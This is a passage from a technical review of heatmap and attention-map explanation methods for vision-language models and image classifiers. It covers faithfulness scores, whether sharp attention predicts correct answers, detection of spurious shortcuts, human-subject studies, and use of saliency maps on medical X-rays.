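| Chefer and colleagues | 0.110 | 0.137 | 0.081 | 0.099 |
| TAM | 0.082 | 0.114 | 0.070 | 0.081 |
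| LLaVA-CAM | 0.074 | 0.102 | 0.079 | 0.081 |
| Random map | 0.069 | 0.096 | 0.068 | 0.073 |

AttnLRP scores 0.029 higher than the random map, which gets 72% of AttnLRP's score. A single method's scores typically have a standard deviation of 0.10 to 0.14 across questions. The lead is statistically significant because there were many questions, but it is too small to predict which method will do better on a particular picture.

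Another reason for caution is that rollout scores almost the same as AttnLRP. Rollout would produce the same map for "yes" and "no", so it can hardly be among the best explanations of why the model said "yes".

Much of the score depends on the question and the model, because every map eventually removes everything. The interaction is then the same for all methods, and a good map only reaches that point sooner. On all three datasets, the random map scored higher on InternVL than AttnLRP did on either of the other two models. Ky and colleagues account for such differences with a statistical model that separates the effect of the method from those of the question, the dataset and the model, and AttnLRP's advantage is still 0.029. This adjustment makes the average comparison between methods fair, but a raw score of 0.10 for one map cannot be interpreted on its own.

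The score also has a more serious problem when the text and image are redundant. Suppose one patch and one word contain all the evidence. A good map ranks both in the top tenth, while a random map ranks them anywhere. Using the interactions from the earlier table, their expected scores are:

| Case | Good map | Random map |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | +0.405 | +0.15 |
| Either is enough | −0.405 | −0.15 |

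When either the image or the text is enough on its own, the good map reaches the negative interaction sooner and gets the lower score, whereas the two maps at least tied on the deletion test. Ky and colleagues chose datasets meant to make the image necessary, and the average scores are positive, so this reversal may not have affected most of their questions. It would matter on datasets where the text often reveals the answer, the situation the new score was designed for.

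Dividing each score by the interaction with everything removed would correct this. The good map would then get 0.90 and the random map 0.33 in both cases. The division becomes unstable when that interaction is close to zero, so questions where this happens would have to be left out.

Ky and colleagues compared their score with a more exact calculation of the interaction on 200 examples and found a rank correlation of 0.92. This supports using the score as a faster approximation, which took 11 seconds per example instead of 281. It does not show that the score measures the quality of a map, because the correlation was 0.90 even for random maps. That suggests both calculations mostly reflect how strongly each question makes the model combine its inputs.

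The low scores of TAM and LLaVA-CAM are therefore not enough to show that their heatmaps are poor. Ky and colleagues suggest that these methods highlight conspicuous objects instead of the evidence that the model combined with the question. But the score also depends on how well a method ranks the words, so a method with a good image map and a poor word ranking would score badly. Removing the same words for every method would isolate the effect of the image map. When Chen, Guo and colleagues tested only the image, using object words in captions from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, TAM's insertion area was 0.58, compared with 0.42 for LLaVA-CAM.

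*GridVQA-X* (2026) avoids some of these uncertainties by testing explanation methods on specially built models. One has to combine the image and the text, while another has learned a shortcut. A method should show an interaction in the first and the shortcut in the second. Because the correct result is known in advance, a low score is easier to attribute to the method than to the question.

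## What people can conclude from a heatmap

A method that does well on all these tests can still mislead people who use its maps to judge more than which regions affected an output. They may conclude that the model's answer is right, that the model has not learned a shortcut, or that they now know when to rely on it. In a hospital, they may assume the bright area is where the disease is. All of these conclusions need evidence beyond the map.

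### A sharp map and a right answer

If a model is asked about a dog and its attention map shows one tight spot on the dog, the answer may seem trustworthy. Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, tested whether sharp attention goes with correct answers in LLaVA-1.5-7B, PaliGemma-3B and Qwen2-VL-7B. They averaged the attention over heads and answer words to get each patch's share $m_s$, and measured how spread out it was by its entropy:

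$$H=-\sum_s m_s\log m_s$$

Entropy is zero if one patch gets all the attention and highest if every patch gets the same amount. The researchers also counted the separate bright regions in the map.

Over 3,090 questions, correctness had a correlation of −0.012 with entropy and 0.001 with the number of regions. The 95% intervals rule out a correlation stronger than about 0.05 in either direction.

Mann and colleagues explain the result by the mix of questions, since an average over different types could hide opposite effects. About two-thirds of the questions concerned counting or spatial relations, where good attention may need to cover several objects. About 22% of LLaVA's correct answers came with scattered attention, mostly on questions about the whole scene, such as whether the day was rainy. About 15% of the wrong answers they sampled came with attention tightly on the right object. But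 sharpness was also no better than chance on POPE alone (AUROC 0.50 for all three models), where every question is about an object. Mixed question types cannot explain that, although attention has no right place to go when the object is absent.

Two examples show that a good-looking map can accompany a wrong answer. PaliGemma's attention was concentrated on a dog wearing a collar, but the model answered "No" when asked whether the dog was wearing one. LLaVA's attention formed three separate spots on a picture of three baseball players, but the model answered "Four" with a probability of 0.92.

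A heatmap's sharpness does not measure where the attention falls. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared attention with the regions that people had marked as evidence for each answer. In the deeper layers, the evidence received much more attention than the rest of the picture, whether or not the model answered correctly. So a map can highlight the right evidence even when the answer is wrong.

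They then used the attention to darken the rest of the picture and asked the questions again, which raised accuracy by an average of 5.67 percentage points across eight models. Because of a technical problem, four of the models used attention from Qwen2.5-VL instead of their own, so their gains do not show that they had found the evidence themselves. The other four used their own attention and gained 4.6 to 6.5 points, which better supports the claim. "Seeing" may still be too strong a word, because the questions were mostly about text in documents and photographs, and a model can attend to the right line but misread it.

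Attention may still be relevant to a model's answers. When Mann and colleagues masked the 30% of patches with the most attention, accuracy fell by 8.2 points for LLaVA and 11.3 for PaliGemma. They report no comparison with random patches, and random masking alone lowered a model's score by 6.1 points in the V\* Bench experiment described earlier, so some of the drop may come from hiding any part of the image. Even with a perfect control, the result would show only that answers depend on those patches, and wrong answers can depend on the image too.

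The full attention maps do contain some information about whether an answer is correct. A network trained on maps from all 32 LLaVA layers, with the right answers as labels, predicted which POPE answers were correct with an AUROC of 0.725. A simpler classifier trained on the model's internal state reached 0.956 for LLaVA and 0.971 for Qwen2-VL, but only 0.738 for PaliGemma. A companion paper, *Visuals Lie, Consistency Speaks* (Mann, Xia and colleagues, 2026), reports the same correlations from the same data, so it is not an independent replication. The two papers also give different scores for PaliGemma's internal state on a set of 90 open-ended questions (0.834 and 0.738), which is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

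A more practical check is to ask the model the same question several times, which requires no labelled examples or access to the model's internals. Agreement among ten sampled answers predicted correctness on POPE with an AUROC of 0.78 to 0.81. Unanimous agreement is a better reason to trust an answer than a sharp map, but only 90.8% of unanimous answers were right. All three models are small and no longer recent, so the figures may differ for current ones.

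### Shortcuts nobody suspects

People have used heatmaps to find real shortcuts, such as the reliance on faces and hairstyles in the classifier of doctors and nurses. It is harder to tell whether a map would reveal a shortcut that nobody had thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained networks on hand X-rays (to estimate bone age), knee X-rays (to grade arthritis) and photographs of dogs (to name the breed). In each dataset, they created a possible shortcut by adding a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background to the pictures of one class.

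To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to pictures that the network had put in other classes and counted how many moved to the class associated with the cue. They used networks with a rate above 85% as the shortcut models and networks below 10% as the clean ones. They then compared maps by structural similarity (SSIM). These are the results for the tag on hand X-rays:

| Maps compared | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
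|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model on a tagged X-ray, and a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Clean model on a tagged X-ray, and a map of the tag alone | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Shortcut and clean models on the same untagged X-ray | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The first row shows that the methods can find a visible tag when the X-ray contains one. The second row shows a high risk of false alarms, because the clean model's maps also resembled the tag. For dogs, the clean model's gradient maps resembled it more than the shortcut model's did (0.76 against 0.71).

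The last row covers an analyst who does not know about the tag and happens to look only at X-rays without one. Guided backpropagation gave very similar maps for the two models, so nothing would look wrong. The gradient maps were less alike, but this is hard to interpret without knowing how much maps from two clean models differ. Someone checking a single model also has no clean version to compare it with.

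Blur was difficult even when the analyst knew about it. On the hand X-rays, the scores for the first row were between 0.13 and 0.21, consistent with Zhou and colleagues' results for planted artefacts that are hard to see. Some shortcuts may have no clear location. Badgeley and colleagues reported in 2019 that a model for detecting hip fractures relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray, and it is unclear what a heatmap should highlight in that case.

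Adebayo and colleagues also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive a class prediction is to a concept, such as a hospital tag, that the user defines with examples. Influence functions rank the training pictures by their effect on a prediction. Both methods also depend on someone suspecting the right cue, because TCAV detected the tag and stripes only if someone thought to test for them, and influence functions helped only if the picture being explained contained the cue.

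In a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, participants rated from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some were warned about possible shortcuts. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Clean model, no warning | Shortcut model, no warning | Clean model, warning | Shortcut model, warning |
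|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the shortcut model only when they had both TCAV and a warning. Heatmaps helped somewhat, since the median rating was one point lower for the shortcut model with or without a warning. But that median was 3, the middle of the scale, so the typical participant doubted the model but did not reject it.

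Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, argue that the maps contain more information than these results suggest. They trained 100 shortcut networks and 100 clean ones on pictures of simple shapes, then trained a separate classifier to tell from a single heatmap which kind of network had produced it. On networks it had not seen, the classifier's accuracy was 80% when the shortcut was a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise over the whole picture. Guessing would give 50%. Accuracy was higher, at 84% to 90%, for pictures from the affected class that did not contain the shortcut.

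They also found in a simple test that maps of pure noise scored 0.965 on the similarity measure in the first row of the X-ray table, almost as high as perfect maps, which scored 1. A high score on that measure therefore doesn't by itself show that a method found the cue.

This result is good evidence that heatmaps contain traces of a shortcut, but weak evidence that a person could find an unknown one. The classifier learned from the heatmaps of 140 networks, each labelled as shortcut or clean, and was then tested on the same shortcut. Cardozo and colleagues say that people often cannot see the differences the classifier used.

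An ordinary-looking map does not rule out a shortcut. An analyst who suspects one, from a map or a hunch, can add the suspected cue to other pictures and count how many predictions change, as Adebayo and colleagues did to classify their networks. This measures reliance on the cue directly, without a map. To look for shortcuts nobody has thought of, the analyst can test the model on pictures from another source, such as a different hospital. If accuracy drops sharply, the model may depend on something specific to the original data.

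### Whether maps help people judge a model

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each to test whether explanations help people recognise a model's mistakes. In one task, participants saw a photograph of a bird and a Grad-CAM map for the model's prediction, without the name of the species, and judged whether the prediction was correct. They accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the wrong ones. For ImageNet photographs, the figures were 70.8% and 55.2%.

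If the bird classifier is right 80% of the time and people accept its predictions at these rates, 81% of the accepted predictions will be right, so people's judgement adds almost nothing. At the ImageNet rates, the figure would be 84%. Kim and colleagues attribute the high acceptance of wrong predictions to confirmation bias. But the study had no group that saw no maps, so we cannot tell how much of this acceptance came from the maps and how much came from people's tendency to assume that a model is right.

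In another task, people saw maps for four possible species and chose the one they thought correct. They chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right but only 26.4% when it was wrong, close to the 25% expected from guessing. When asked instead which species the model had predicted, they answered correctly 53.6% of the time even when that prediction was wrong. The maps evidently gave people some idea of what the model had predicted, but not of whether the prediction was correct. One would expect this from faithful maps, because a region that leads a model to the wrong species can look as convincing as one that leads it to the right species.

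*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticises HIVE for asking people to rate vague qualities on detailed scales. That objection matters less when the task is to choose among four maps. A more important limitation is that the participants were not bird experts. An expert might notice when a map highlights a feature that does not distinguish the species.

The results are better when people use heatmaps to learn how a model behaves. In the experiments of *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), 1,150 people studied examples of a classifier's decisions and then predicted its decisions on new pictures. Some had heatmaps while studying, but nobody had them during the test. The maps clearly helped with a deliberately biased classifier of huskies and wolves, helped modestly with a classifier of leaves, and did not help people predict errors on ImageNet.

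Heatmaps probably suit the husky and wolf images because the same visible bias appears in many of them. The classifier was wrong on half of the examples shown, so people could not predict its decisions well just by recognising the animals. One group saw maps that marked visually conspicuous areas and did not depend on the classifier. According to *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), this group predicted the classifier's decisions less well than people who had no maps. An uninformative heatmap can therefore be worse than none, which is another reason to compare methods with trivial controls before showing their maps to users.

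*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) also found promising but inconclusive evidence that saliency maps help experts working with a model. Experts who saw saliency maps along with a concept-based explanation were 81.7% accurate, compared with 75% for those who saw only the concepts. The sample was small, and the difference was not statistically significant ($p=0.09$, one-sided).

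More faithful maps should help people, though perhaps not everyone. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) gave 200 people explanations of a simulated AI that classified time series, and varied their correctness from 55% to 100%. Fewer people could predict the AI's decisions when the explanations were less correct. But even with fully correct explanations, only some people predicted well above chance, and some who made accurate predictions described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. People's ratings of the explanations were related to their performance only when the explanations were fully correct. The experiment did not use images, so the size of the effect may not carry over to heatmaps, but the results are a good reason not to rely on users' own impressions of whether an explanation helped.

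The maps people prefer are also not necessarily the most faithful. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, asked 33 people to mark objects and ideas in seven artworks and then rank CLIP heatmaps from seven methods by how well they matched the marks. CLIP Surgery, LeGrad and ScoreCAM, which masks the image according to the model's feature maps, ranked highest. Participants agreed closely about the maps for flowers in a Monet but much less about those for "lustful" in a portrait of a musician. These rankings measure how plausible the maps look to people and, like the study of altered CLIP queries, do not show which maps best explain CLIP's scores.

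Schneider suggests that scattered and inconsistent maps for "thief" in a crucifixion scene mean that CLIP has no transferable visual concept of a thief. That is possible, but the methods may also have failed to show what CLIP uses. Covering each of the two thieves and measuring how the score changes would help distinguish these explanations.

A study can test whether a map helps people judge a particular model by comparing three groups. One group sees the model's output with the map, one sees the output alone, and one sees the output with a control map. All three should predict the model's decisions, or decide when to accept them, on a set of pictures including many that the model gets wrong.

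### Heatmaps on medical images

A faithful heatmap highlights the parts of an X-ray that the classifier relied on, so a doctor who takes the highlighted area for the location of the disease may be misled. When pneumonia is in both lungs, either lung may be enough for the classifier to detect it, so the map may highlight only one. The classifier might also rely on a sign of treatment, such as a chest tube, in which case the map would highlight the tube.

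Studies of chest X-rays have found that heatmaps locate disease less well than specially trained networks or people do. Arun and colleagues reported in 2021 that maps from several common methods located pneumonia and collapsed lungs less well than networks trained to find or outline them. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared maps with outlines drawn by radiologists. Grad-CAM generally did better than the other methods, but every method did worse than a human benchmark. These results are evidence against using the maps to locate disease, but not evidence that the maps are unfaithful to the model.

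Small abnormalities are a particular concern because many heatmaps are coarse. Schneider's results illustrate the problem, although they come from paintings, a very different kind of image. On one dataset, boxes drawn around the bright regions of CLIP Surgery maps roughly matched 75% of large objects but only 21% of objects that covered less than 1% of the picture.

Maps can be more useful in medicine when they highlight something other than the disease. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) describes a study in which interpretability methods revealed that some systems for detecting COVID-19 on chest X-rays relied on confounding factors instead of signs of the disease. But a suspicious highlight still needs checking. In Adebayo and colleagues' experiments with knee X-rays, the similarity between gradient maps and the hospital tag was 0.51 for the model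 that relied on the tag and 0.42 for the model that did not, so a doctor who saw a bright tag on one map could hardly tell which model had produced it.

Before doctors use a map to locate disease, researchers should compare the map with radiologists' outlines, using the same model and the same disease. If the model misses a patient's disease, they should count that case as a failure, as Kuturin and colleagues did with undetected edits. They should also compare the outlines with a map of where the disease usually occurs, since some abnormalities nearly always appear in the same part of the body. Even a map that overlaps well with the outlines may not improve diagnoses. To test whether it does, researchers would need to compare doctors who see the model's prediction and the map with doctors who see only the prediction.
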